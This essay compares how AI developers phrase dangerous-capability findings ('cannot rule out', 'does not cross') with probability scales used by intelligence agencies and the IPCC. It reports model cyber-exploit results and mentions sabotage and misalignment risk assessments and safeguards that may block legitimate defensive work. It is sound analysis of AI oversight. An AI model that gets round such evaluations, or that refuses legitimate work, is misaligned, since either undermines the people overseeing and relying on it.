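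Twenty-five days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met this definition. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, opening a single file in a hardened browser let Astra take over the computer, and Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

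The finding doesn't show how probable OpenAI thought Critical was in early August. OpenAI might have put the chance at 20% and been surprised by the later tests, or at 95% and been waiting for confirmation. *Path to Astra* describes the August position as an assessment that Astra "might reach" the level, and Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, uses "may". Both are fair paraphrases, but they are as uninformative as the original. A company that runs hospitals or power stations would have had good reason to want that probability in August, since the finding came only two days before OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release.

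Because "Critical" describes capability before safeguards, OpenAI could also say in the same post that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind has a more structured way to report that a model is close to a threshold. Its thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. The company also sets an "alert threshold" on its early warning tests so that it can respond before a model reaches a CCL. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted by the governance-analysis site ConductAtlas, the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro had the same result, and Google continued to apply mitigations.

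Gemini 3.1 Pro passed Google's early warning threshold, but Google judged it to be below the capability level itself. This is more informative than "cannot rule out", but readers still do not learn how sure Google was of that judgement, and they cannot compare it with OpenAI's. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after it passed three warning tests. Google may have reached a different conclusion because its model was less capable or because Google required more evidence of danger.

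### Safeguards without a probability

"Cannot rule out" makes much more sense as part of a decision rule than as a description of risk. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it, so uncertainty was enough to trigger them. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made the same point in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, describing the danger as a novice terrorist using the model to make a far more destructive weapon.

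A developer following this rule doesn't need a precise probability. Suppose that a set of safeguards costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion if the model turned out to be dangerous. The safeguards are worth their cost whenever the probability of danger exceeds

$10 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.1%.

Once a developer is sure that the probability is above the threshold for requiring safeguards, it would make the same decision at 0.2% as at 90%, and more research into the exact probability would only delay the safeguards.

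Another advantage of the rule is that developers must show that a model is safe before they can leave out the added safeguards. If they had to add safeguards only after proving that a model was dangerous, a company could avoid the expense by testing badly. Under Anthropic's rule, if the tests are too poor to rule out the danger, the safeguards have to stay. Anthropic also found that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, and a company that waited for certainty before adding safeguards might release several models in the meantime. A precaution that proves unnecessary can usually be reversed. Anthropic, for example, reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Claude Opus 4 if further study showed that the model did not need them.

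People concerned with biological weapons have generally approved of the decision to classify ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. One OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but thought that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, presented the decision in *Risky Business* as a practice for other developers to follow.

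There are strong reasons for the developer to act on this rule, but they don't justify leaving out the probability. Readers outside the company have different decisions to make. Suppose an electricity company could protect itself from AI-assisted attacks for a tenth of what an attack would cost. It should pay if the chance of an attack is above 10%, but a statement compatible with both 0.1% and 90% doesn't help it estimate that chance. The developer could follow the same rule and add a rough probability range. Google DeepMind called its estimates of the harm from weapons scenarios involving Gemini 3 Pro "highly uncertain" but still found them useful for deciding which scenarios to prioritize.

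Repetition may also weaken the warning. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating its "other recent models" as High in biology too, so the label no longer distinguished one release from the next. Some of the repetition comes from saturated tests. Anthropic regarded one of its virology tests as saturated because even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had confidently placed below the threshold, exceeded the expert average of 22%. Developers cannot use a test that every new model passes to show that a model is below the threshold. Unless they replace such tests, they will say "cannot rule out" more often, and readers will not know whether the models have become more dangerous or the tests have become too easy.

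Precaution also has drawbacks for users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

### "No evidence that"

"No evidence that the model is dangerous" and "cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" can both be true of the same model, although they sound like opposites. A developer that has run no tests can truthfully say both. Companies with the same evidence can therefore choose between the two statements based on whether they want to reassure people or seem careful.

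What "no evidence" is worth depends on how often the test would miss the danger. Suppose that experts give a model a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability. They run a test that finds the capability half the time when it is there and never reports it when it is not. The test finds nothing. The probability that the model has the capability is now

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 11%.

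Out of a hundred such models, twenty would have the capability, and the test would find it in ten of them. The result for the other ninety would be "no evidence", though ten of those would also have the capability. A developer could report that result accurately and leave most readers thinking the danger had gone, when its probability had only fallen from 20% to about 11%.

If the test missed the capability only 5% of the time, the same negative result would reduce the probability to about 1.2%. A negative result from a second test that, like the original, misses the capability half the time would reduce the probability from 11% to about 6%, provided that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If both fail because the model does badly with the software that the testers gave it, the probability stays at 11%.

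Developers try to account for capabilities their tests might miss. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI said that its cyber results were probably "lower bounds on model capability", because better tools or prompting could bring out more. In biology tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold, so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability. Anthropic ran its weapons-planning trial on a version of Claude without safeguards for a similar reason. These precautions make "no evidence" more informative, but calculating how much more requires an estimate of the remaining miss rate.

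### "Unlikely to enable" and "does not cross"

"Unlikely to enable" contains a likelihood term, so it commits the developer to a probability below 50%. In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic wrote that expert testing suggested the model was "still unlikely" to give experts substantial help with novel weapons, and concluded that it was "still far" from the next threshold, ASL-4. Anthropic didn't give a probability range for "unlikely", and whether the conclusion follows depends on that range. At 1% the conclusion seems fair, but at 30%, which US intelligence analysts would also call "unlikely", few people would describe the model as far from the threshold.

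"Does not cross the threshold" sounds the most certain of these phrases because it expresses no doubt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* used a version of it for GPT-5.2-Codex, the last model in that series before the February precaution. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI added that it expected models to cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". Readers could infer from this forecast, but not from the verdict alone, that the model was probably close to the threshold.

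Anthropic's November 2025 verdict on Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much doubt the phrase can cover. Anthropic determined that the model "does not cross" two thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. But it wrote that confidently ruling them out was "becoming increasingly difficult", and that the case on weapons was less clear than it would have liked. On automated research, the model's benchmark scores were just high enough that Anthropic could not straightforwardly rule the threshold out. So Anthropic also relied on its impressions of how the model handled long tasks and on a survey of 18 employees who used it heavily, none of whom thought it could fully replace a junior researcher.

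Claude Opus 4 scored inside an acceptable limit in its weapons-planning trial, and Anthropic said it could not rule the danger out. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the limits at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic said the model did not cross it. The difference is defensible because the benchmarks for Opus 4.5 consisted of short tasks, while a junior researcher has to work coherently for weeks. But Anthropic looked for further evidence after the model reached its preset limits, and putting the burden of proof on the developer protects the public less if the developer can change the test at that point. How much the employee survey adds depends on whether those employees would have noticed the capability, so the problem of missed detection applies here too.

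In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the verdict and the caveat for Claude Opus 4.6, this time relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 people. It acknowledged that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for more capable models, to avoid depending on close calls about this threshold. Later that month, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic moved away from fixed safety levels and towards written arguments about the overall risk, which it now summarises with ratings such as "very low".

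## The intelligence agencies' experience

In 1951, senior US intelligence officials discovered by accident that they disagreed about the meaning of a phrase they had all approved. The phrase, "a serious possibility", described the chance that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. It appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a report that gives policymakers the joint judgement of the US agencies. The Office of National Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had just issued the report.

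A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent, a historian who soon became the office's director, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, which had agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

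About twenty specialists had also worked on the draft, and a committee of the agencies had reviewed it. None of them had noticed the disagreement, because people who thought an attack improbable and people who thought it probable could both accept "serious possibility". The estimate was the office's twenty-ninth, and Kent began to wonder whether the Board had really agreed on the others.

### Kent's scale and the "poets"

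Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, started with the word "possible". Kent wrote that it is possible for any horse in a ten-horse race to win, even one with three legs, so the word doesn't indicate the odds. They decided to use it only for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. The phrase "serious possibility" broke that rule, and it implied odds without specifying them.

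Kent and Foster drew up a scale for events whose chances the analysts could estimate. They first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but abandoned this version because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. Their second version started from the numbers and had five levels.

| Kent's phrase | Central value | Margin | Resulting range |
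|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |

The ranges leave a gap between 12% and 20%, so the scale has no phrase for a 15% chance. Kent also listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which centres on 30%, but told his readers that "unlikely" meant about 25%. The difference is within his margin and does little harm, but it suggests that a scale is hard to keep consistent, even for its inventor.

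The synonyms also caused trouble when combined. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a strict reader of "we believe it likely" could multiply them and get 56%. Kent thought only "likely" should count. He also worried that calling a 30% chance "improbable" would sound more dismissive than the analyst intended, but the only remedy he could suggest was to use a few more words.

Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet said his artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. Others defended phrases such as "may well" for cases where the evidence would never support "probably", because these phrases convey a flavour that "probably" does not. Kent answered that the flavour was one of odds, so the writer was giving odds while avoiding responsibility for them. According to Scoblic's *Beacon and Warning*, a colleague objected that quoting odds of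 50-50 would make the agency look like a betting shop. Kent replied that he would "rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet".

They also argued that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that a reader who takes words loosely will miss a careful writer's exact meaning. Kent admitted that this was true and said he deplored it, but he had no answer to it.

Some offices pinned the chart to their walls, and a few supporters wanted it printed inside the back cover of every NIE. Other officials laughed at it or never found out what it was. Foster, Kent's only firm ally, left early on. The list of accepted synonyms grew too long to fit inside the cover, and no drafter could tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just written was against the rules. Even people who liked definitions used incompatible ones. Photo-interpreters, who identify objects in aerial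 pictures, used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain". Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and tried to convert his colleagues one at a time.

### Wark's survey

Kent published this account in 1964 in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In the same issue, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts came from the State Department, the Defense Intelligence Agency and five CIA offices, and the policy officers from staffs at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts assigned a probability to each of 41 expressions or marked it "Not Applicable", while the policy officers answered a simplified version of the questionnaire. Wark counted a consensus on an expression if at least 70% of the answers fell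 within 10 points of the most common answer and fewer than 20% of respondents rejected the question.

Sixteen expressions passed, including "probably", "likely", "unlikely" and the terms for near-certainty. The table gives some of the results.

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers' most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points of it |
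|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Could | 50% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% | 70% | 54% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

Thirteen years after the 1951 Yugoslavia estimate, analysts still disagreed about what probability its phrase "serious possibility" expressed. Their answers had two separate peaks, and the significant answers ranged from 25% to 95%.

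Kent had treated "we believe" and "we estimate" as equivalents of "probable", but analysts reached no consensus on "believe", and at least a fifth of them declined to give "estimate" a number. They agreed more when either verb appeared in sentences from real reports about what would not happen, where most put the probability near 80%. They agreed much less on other sentences. After reading that analysts "do not expect" North Korea to change its attitude, respondents put the chance of further provocations anywhere from 5% to 95%.

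Wark concluded that policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than analysts did. His figures show this for several of the strongest terms, such as "highly likely". But the two groups gave the same probability for "unlikely", and policy officers assigned a higher probability to "serious possibility" than analysts did, the reverse of what had happened over Yugoslavia.

There is reason for some caution about the consensus. When a respondent marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so a person who thought that "may" could mean anything from 10% to 90% appears in the results as 50%. Part of the consensus that "may" means 50% could therefore have come from people who thought it meant almost anything. Wark also suspected that many opponents of numerical definitions had not returned the form, though only one of the 303 people who did return it rejected numbers for every expression.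 A published scale is less necessary for "probably" than for "possibly", because most readers already roughly agree on what "probably" means. Wark did not ask about "very low" or "cannot rule out", the phrases AI developers rely on most.

### The words analysts used

Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted estimative words in the key judgements of 120 NIEs, twenty from each decade between the 1950s and the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", as in "X will happen". It appeared 717 times, about six times per estimate, and its frequency hardly changed between decades.

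More than 90% of both groups in Wark's survey took "will" to mean a probability of 90–100%. Yet *Saying One Thing And Doing Another* (2008), a blog post by Kesselman's thesis adviser, quotes Michael Hayden, then CIA director, saying that the agencies "cannot claim certainty" for their judgements. Some of the 717 predictions may have justified the word "will", and a count can't show how many came true. But a scale for hedged words doesn't apply to an unhedged judgement, or to an AI developer's statement that a model "does not cross" a threshold.

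When analysts did hedge a judgement, they relied on "probably" and "likely". They rarely used the other seven words that the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which now produces NIEs, had approved by 2008. In effect, they used one word for events they were sure of and two interchangeable words for events they thought more likely than not.

The armed forces were keener on numbers. When General Daniel Graham, who had worked in Kent's office, reorganised estimates at DIA, the agency printed Kent's table inside the cover. Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* (2014) that DIA began an experiment in January 1976 in which analysts gave a percentage for the probability of each judgement and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages but few liked the letters, so DIA kept only the percentages.

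The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio thinks it ended mainly because the officials who had pushed for it left. Analysts also feared that a percentage would make a hunch look better founded than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote some of these reports, blamed a lack of training and the agency's failure to track which judgements turned out right. Without that record, nobody could tell whether the percentages were well calibrated.

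A 1977 CIA study drew on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence and found little demand for numbers. Readers seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", although they admitted that the words meant different things to different people. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the words conveyed what the writers meant, since the chairman of the Policy Planning Staff would presumably have been satisfied with "serious possibility" too if he had not happened to ask Kent about it.

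Individual estimates sometimes came with their own scales. A 1983 NIE on the Soviet space programme defined "very low" as less than 10% and "very high" as more than 90%. That "very low" band may have been sensible for forecasts about space stations, but few people would accept it for Anthropic's "very low" risk of catastrophe, since it would include a chance of one in eleven.

### From an explanatory page to a directive

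The agencies returned to the problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and their mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2005 an official commission on the Iraq failure criticised analysts for not adequately stating the basis of their most important judgements. The NIC soon began adding a page titled "What We Mean When We Say" to its estimates. The page ranked seven probability terms from "remote" to "almost certainly", without numbers, and explained high, moderate and low confidence by the quality of the information behind a judgement.

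On the same page, the NIC defined two expressions that most scales omit. "Might" meant that analysts could not assess the likelihood, which was Kent's rule for "possible". "We cannot rule out" referred to an unlikely or remote event whose consequences were serious enough to mention, so the phrase implied a probability with an upper limit somewhere below 50%. OpenAI applied the phrase to Astra 25 days before announcing that the model met its definition of Critical. An official who knew the NIC's usage could reasonably have read the first statement to mean that Astra was unlikely to meet that definition.

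A common scale with numbers took another decade. ODNI issued the first version of ICD 203 in 2007, and its staff drafted standards for expressing uncertainty over the next year, but the office never approved them. In 2011 the National Research Council urged the agencies to attach numerical probabilities to their forecasts whenever possible. ODNI included the current scale in the January 2015 version, almost 64 years after the Yugoslavia estimate. ICD 203 binds every agency, whereas Kent had relied on persuasion and DIA on a few enthusiasts. Later technical amendments set up an independent ombudsman's office and required annual training in the standards, but did not change the scale.

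Analysts must now take their likelihood terms from one of two parallel sets, one built around "likely" and the other around "probable". If they mix the two, they must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. ODNI describes confidence as resting on the analyst's understanding of the topic and on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence, but it requires analysts to explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, which developments would make them more or less certain.

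ODNI's rule is that analysts should not combine a likelihood term and a confidence level in one sentence. Suppose an analyst writes, "We have low confidence that an attack is very likely." The reader cannot tell whether the analyst puts the chance at 80–95% on thin evidence or doubts that it is that high. Under the rule, she would write that an attack is very likely and, in a separate sentence, that her confidence is low because the judgement depends on a single source. Even professionals can confuse the two. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, cites a finding that US analysts used likelihood terms to express how confident they were. The rule's weakness is that someone may quote the first sentence without the warning in the second.

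### The gaps in the British yardstick

Britain made its probability yardstick a professional standard through the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that oversees analysts' methods across government. PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* commits every member of the Intelligence Analysis Profession who does all-source assessment to using the yardstick. PHIA (2025) also publishes common standards for rigour and language, which individual organisations may expand. The UK government released its current guidance on the yardstick the same day, in March 2025.

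An earlier Ministry of Defence scale, which Foreknowledge (2012) reproduced, had no gaps. "Unlikely" meant less than 10%, "may" or "possibly" 10–60%, "likely" 60–90% and "will" more than 90%. The gaps in the present yardstick therefore look deliberate, most plausibly to keep neighbouring terms apart. On the US scale, two analysts who estimate 19% and 21% must use different terms although they hardly disagree. The British bands for "highly unlikely" and "unlikely" stop at about 20% and start at about 25%, so moving from one to the other should reflect a difference of at least five points. Kent gave up his eleven levels out of a similar concern about distinctions that the evidence could not support.

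The drawback is that an analyst with good grounds for an estimate of 22% has no term for it. She has to round down to "highly unlikely" or up to "unlikely", so a reader who looks up the band will be slightly wrong about her estimate. The word "about" before most of the boundaries allows for this but makes them less exact.

### Objections from analysts

Some analysts think hedged language fails their readers. One man, who had spent twenty years in the profession and contributed to NIEs in the 1990s, defended "will" in a comment on *Saying One Thing And Doing Another*. He wrote that analysts owed their readers a clear-cut judgement even when the information was muddled. Kesselman's adviser agreed that they owed readers a best guess, but thought they should give it using a likelihood term and a statement of confidence. The adviser's view seems stronger. An analyst who always uses "likely" to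 mean 55–80% doesn't pretend to be certain, but she still makes a claim that can turn out badly wrong over many forecasts.

Canadian analysts had different reasons for avoiding numbers, according to a 2015 paper by Alan Barnes that Dhami cites. They found probabilities hard to calculate when the uncertainty came from a lack of knowledge, and they worried about false precision and about managers using the numbers to score their performance. The worry about scoring is understandable, but being able to score numbers is a large part of what makes them useful to readers. AI developers have a similar reason for reluctance, since critics and regulators can hold them to a published probability.

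The profession has not agreed on its terms either. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls for a new US yardstick that would suit readers and analysts better, and defines "possible" as 30–50%, although Kent had spent years trying to stop his colleagues from using that word for any particular odds.

### What adoption has achieved

The clearest benefit of a fixed scale is that outsiders can check the judgements, even if policymakers have never seen the scale. Abbot Smith, who succeeded Kent as director, concluded that a complete statistical audit of the NIEs was impossible. Scoblic says one reason was that analysts had often expressed their judgements as vague degrees of confidence. ODNI's bands remove that obstacle.

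ODNI reviews reports for compliance with its standards, but these reviews don't show whether policymakers understand the terms as ODNI defines them. The directive doesn't require analysts to put the percentages beside the words, so a busy official may go by the words' ordinary meaning.

The ordinary meaning of a term can differ from its official one. In Wark's survey, 79% of policy officers placed "unlikely" between 10% and 30%. ODNI's band runs from 20% to 45%, so the two ranges overlap only between 20% and 30%. An analyst who estimates a 40% chance of war and calls it "unlikely" is following the directive, but most of the officials Wark surveyed would have taken her to mean 30% or less.

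## The IPCC's two scales

ODNI left high, moderate and low confidence undefined, but IPCC authors have had a written procedure for choosing a confidence level since 2010, when Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote them a four-page guidance note. Authors judge the evidence first and give a probability only if the evidence can support one.

### From evidence to likelihood

A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. The team then rates the degree of agreement as low, medium or high.

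The team uses these two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels. There is no formula for this, so two teams could both find medium evidence and high agreement and still choose different levels, although better evidence and closer agreement should each raise confidence. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should publish those two ratings without a confidence level.

Whether the team can add a likelihood term depends on how much scientists know about the quantity. If scientists know that rainfall in a region will increase but not by how much, the team can state only its confidence in the increase. If they can estimate a probability, the team can add a term such as "likely". If they have a full probability distribution, the team should publish it, because Mastrandrea and colleagues preferred a range such as "90–95%" to any of their own terms.

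IPCC authors may omit the confidence level beside a likelihood term if confidence is high or very high. When the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as a fact, without any qualifiers. Readers who know these rules can interpret a missing qualifier, but readers of Anthropic's February table had no such rules.

The note also requires authors to include in the chapter a "traceable account" of their reasoning for each key finding. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. If the members of Kent's Board had done this in 1951, they would have found out what each of them meant by "a serious possibility".

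### One finding, word by word

In the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC found that human activities had "likely" warmed the planet by 0.8–1.3°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. Dethier traces this range to three studies, which gave 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C. The IPCC took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three.

Each study had reported a 90% range, which would justify "very likely" on the IPCC's scale, but the IPCC wrote "likely". It had done the same with a similar finding in the Fifth Assessment Report, where it said this was to account for "residual sources of uncertainty". For example, the studies use climate models to estimate how much warming each cause produces, and no method fully captures the error in those estimates.

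"Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so there is up to about a one-in-three chance that the true figure is outside the range. The statement gives no confidence level, which implies that confidence is high or very high. Adding "medium confidence" would have left the range and the 66% unchanged, but it would have shown that the evidence was thinner or the experts more divided.

The same report states as fact, with no likelihood term, that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Together, the two statements show that the authors were sure people had caused some warming but unsure how much. A single rating for "the risk of human-caused warming" could not have made that distinction.

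### How the scheme changed

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change (I), its effects (II) and ways to limit it (III). Only Working Group I used uncertainty terms in the first report, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme. The IPCC first tried to standardise the terms for its third report, but Working Group III did not adopt them.

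For the fourth report, each group could choose its own approach to describing uncertainty. Confidence levels still had numbers attached, so the IPCC had two numerical scales that readers could easily take for probabilities. The report also called it "very likely" that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. That date was wrong by about three centuries, and no scale could have prevented the error.

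In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's methods and advised against using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. In their guidance note for the IPCC's fifth report, Mastrandrea and colleagues kept the five confidence levels but removed their numbers, and left the likelihood scale as it was. The sixth report used the same note.

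The IPCC does not appear to have revised the scheme for the seventh assessment cycle, which began in 2023. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop still cites the 2010 note, though the workshop's organisers wrote the document and the panel has not endorsed it. Slides from the same workshop (IPCC, 2026) list "confidence language" among the requirements of an assessment. A review of the panel's general procedures is due, so the scheme could still change.

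In 2017, a group that included several people with senior roles in the IPCC proposed replacing the confidence levels with five categories of scientific understanding, such as "emerging" and "divergent". In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026), Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, recommend a version of the IPCC guidance for evidence about whether climate policies have worked. They want authors to base confidence on systematic reviews, because confidence statements now often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate.

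### What to do with "likely, medium confidence"

The IPCC's rules seem to discourage pairing a likelihood with medium confidence. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), authors should assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. Yet the IPCC called more than 6°C of warming "very unlikely" with medium confidence, and policymakers have to interpret such statements.

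Suppose a coastal town reads that a flood causing $10 million of damage is "likely (medium confidence)" over the next fifty years. A sea wall that would prevent the damage costs $6 million, so it is worth building if the chance of a flood is above 60%. If the town ignores the confidence level, it reads "likely" as a chance of at least 66% and concludes that it should build.

If the town instead treats "medium" confidence as 50% and multiplies the chance of a flood by it, the chance falls to 33–50% and the wall looks like a waste of money. The guidance forbids treating confidence as a probability. The multiplication also assumes that there will be no flood if the estimate is wrong, but a wrong estimate could be too low as easily as too high.

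The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed that confidence should govern how wide a range of probabilities the town considers. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes their view that a wider range is more likely to include the true value and so deserves higher confidence. The same evidence might support 66–100% with medium confidence and 50–100% with high confidence. For a cheap, reversible decision, such as buying sandbags, the narrower range may be good enough. For an expensive or permanent one, the town should demand more confidence and accept the wider range. The expected damage is then $5–10 million, so the wall may or may not pay for itself, but a town that mainly wants to avoid the worst case would build it.

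This proposal gives the confidence level a purpose without turning it into a second probability. But IPCC authors usually publish one range with one confidence level, so the town cannot know that the wider range should start at 50% rather than 40%. To make the proposal usable, IPCC authors would have to publish both ranges.

Dethier doubts that "likely" gives the town a probability. One of the three warming studies used Bayesian statistics, so its 90% is the probability that the true value lies in the range, given the data and some starting assumptions. Another used classical statistics, in which 90% is the share of ranges that would contain the true value if the method were used many times. The IPCC combined these ranges as if the two percentages meant the same thing. Dethier therefore interprets "likely" as a score for how well a claim fits the evidence according to the best available method,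 and confidence as a judgement of how reliable that method is. He warns against using such scores in a decision calculation "except with extreme care".

This is a convincing description of what the IPCC does, but the town still has to decide about its wall. Dethier mentions that the IPCC could publish how strongly it thinks people should believe each finding. That would help, although the panel would then be doing more than summarising research. His objection is weaker against AI developers' ratings, because those come mostly from the judgement of a company's staff, which is already close to a degree of belief.

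He also gives a useful rule for choosing between the scales. If authors are fairly sure that an overlooked source of error would weaken a finding, they should lower the likelihood. If they don't know whether it would weaken or strengthen the finding, they should lower their confidence instead. By this rule, Anthropic was right to raise its misalignment rating in August, because its doubts were mostly reasons to think the risk was higher.

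### How authors use the terms

The IPCC prints its calibrated terms in italics, which makes them easy to count. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted 3,191 of them in Working Group I's part of the Fifth Assessment Report: 1,979 confidence levels and 1,212 likelihood terms. Medium confidence was typical. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms, such as "very high confidence" and "virtually certain", made up at most 8% of the total in the summaries or the main text of the chapters.

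Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that people are changing the climate. They blame it partly on pressure from opponents of climate science, which makes the IPCC more afraid of overstating a risk than understating it.

The count alone doesn't show that the IPCC was too cautious. That would require checking how often the findings it called "likely" turned out to be true. The count also leaves out the IPCC's firmest conclusions, because statements of fact carry no qualifier. And one certain effect can have many uncertain causes. The IPCC stated as a fact that the climate system had taken up energy since the Industrial Revolution, then rated its confidence in the contributions of ten drivers. Four received high or very high confidence, and six received medium or low. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues recognise this problem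 and suggest giving facts a separate top category.

Kause and colleagues tested whether the experts who write these reports interpret the terms as the guidance intends. In 2018, 346 experts working on the sixth assessment cycle responded to their online survey, though many skipped questions. Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered that question, so the 81% represents 13 people.

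The experts also chose confidence levels for seven combinations of evidence and agreement. The guidance is to give no confidence level when evidence is weak and agreement is low, but only 12% of the experts followed it.

Each expert then gave a range of probabilities for "likely" and for "very unlikely", each paired with high and with medium confidence. They saw every combination once by itself and once in a sentence from an IPCC report.

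| Phrase | IPCC band | Experts' ranges that fell within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The average range for "very unlikely" was 16 points wide, although the official band covers only 10. When the term was paired with medium confidence, the experts' ranges widened and moved towards 50%. Many of them evidently let the confidence level change the probability, contrary to the guidance. Some of these experts were probably new to the IPCC, but they would still be choosing the words.

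Kause and colleagues think their results conflict with the view of Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, because the wider ranges were less accurate. The conflict seems to come from the scoring, which counted an answer as accurate only if it fell inside the official band, so a wider answer was harder to get right.

### Complaints, and why the IPCC keeps the scheme

IPCC sentences can be hard to interpret even with the guidance at hand. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) cites a long sentence about tipping points, which are thresholds for abrupt and irreversible change. The IPCC first called the exact thresholds uncertain, then stated that the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature. It put "medium confidence" in brackets at the end, and a reader cannot tell whether this applies to both statements or only to the second.

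Some authors find the scales a poor fit for their subjects. One social or engineering scientist who took the 2018 survey asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" *Uncertainty* argues that research that authors cannot calibrate, such as interpretive studies of political and cultural change, rarely becomes a "key finding". Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes that the IPCC had not updated the scheme since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were unclear.

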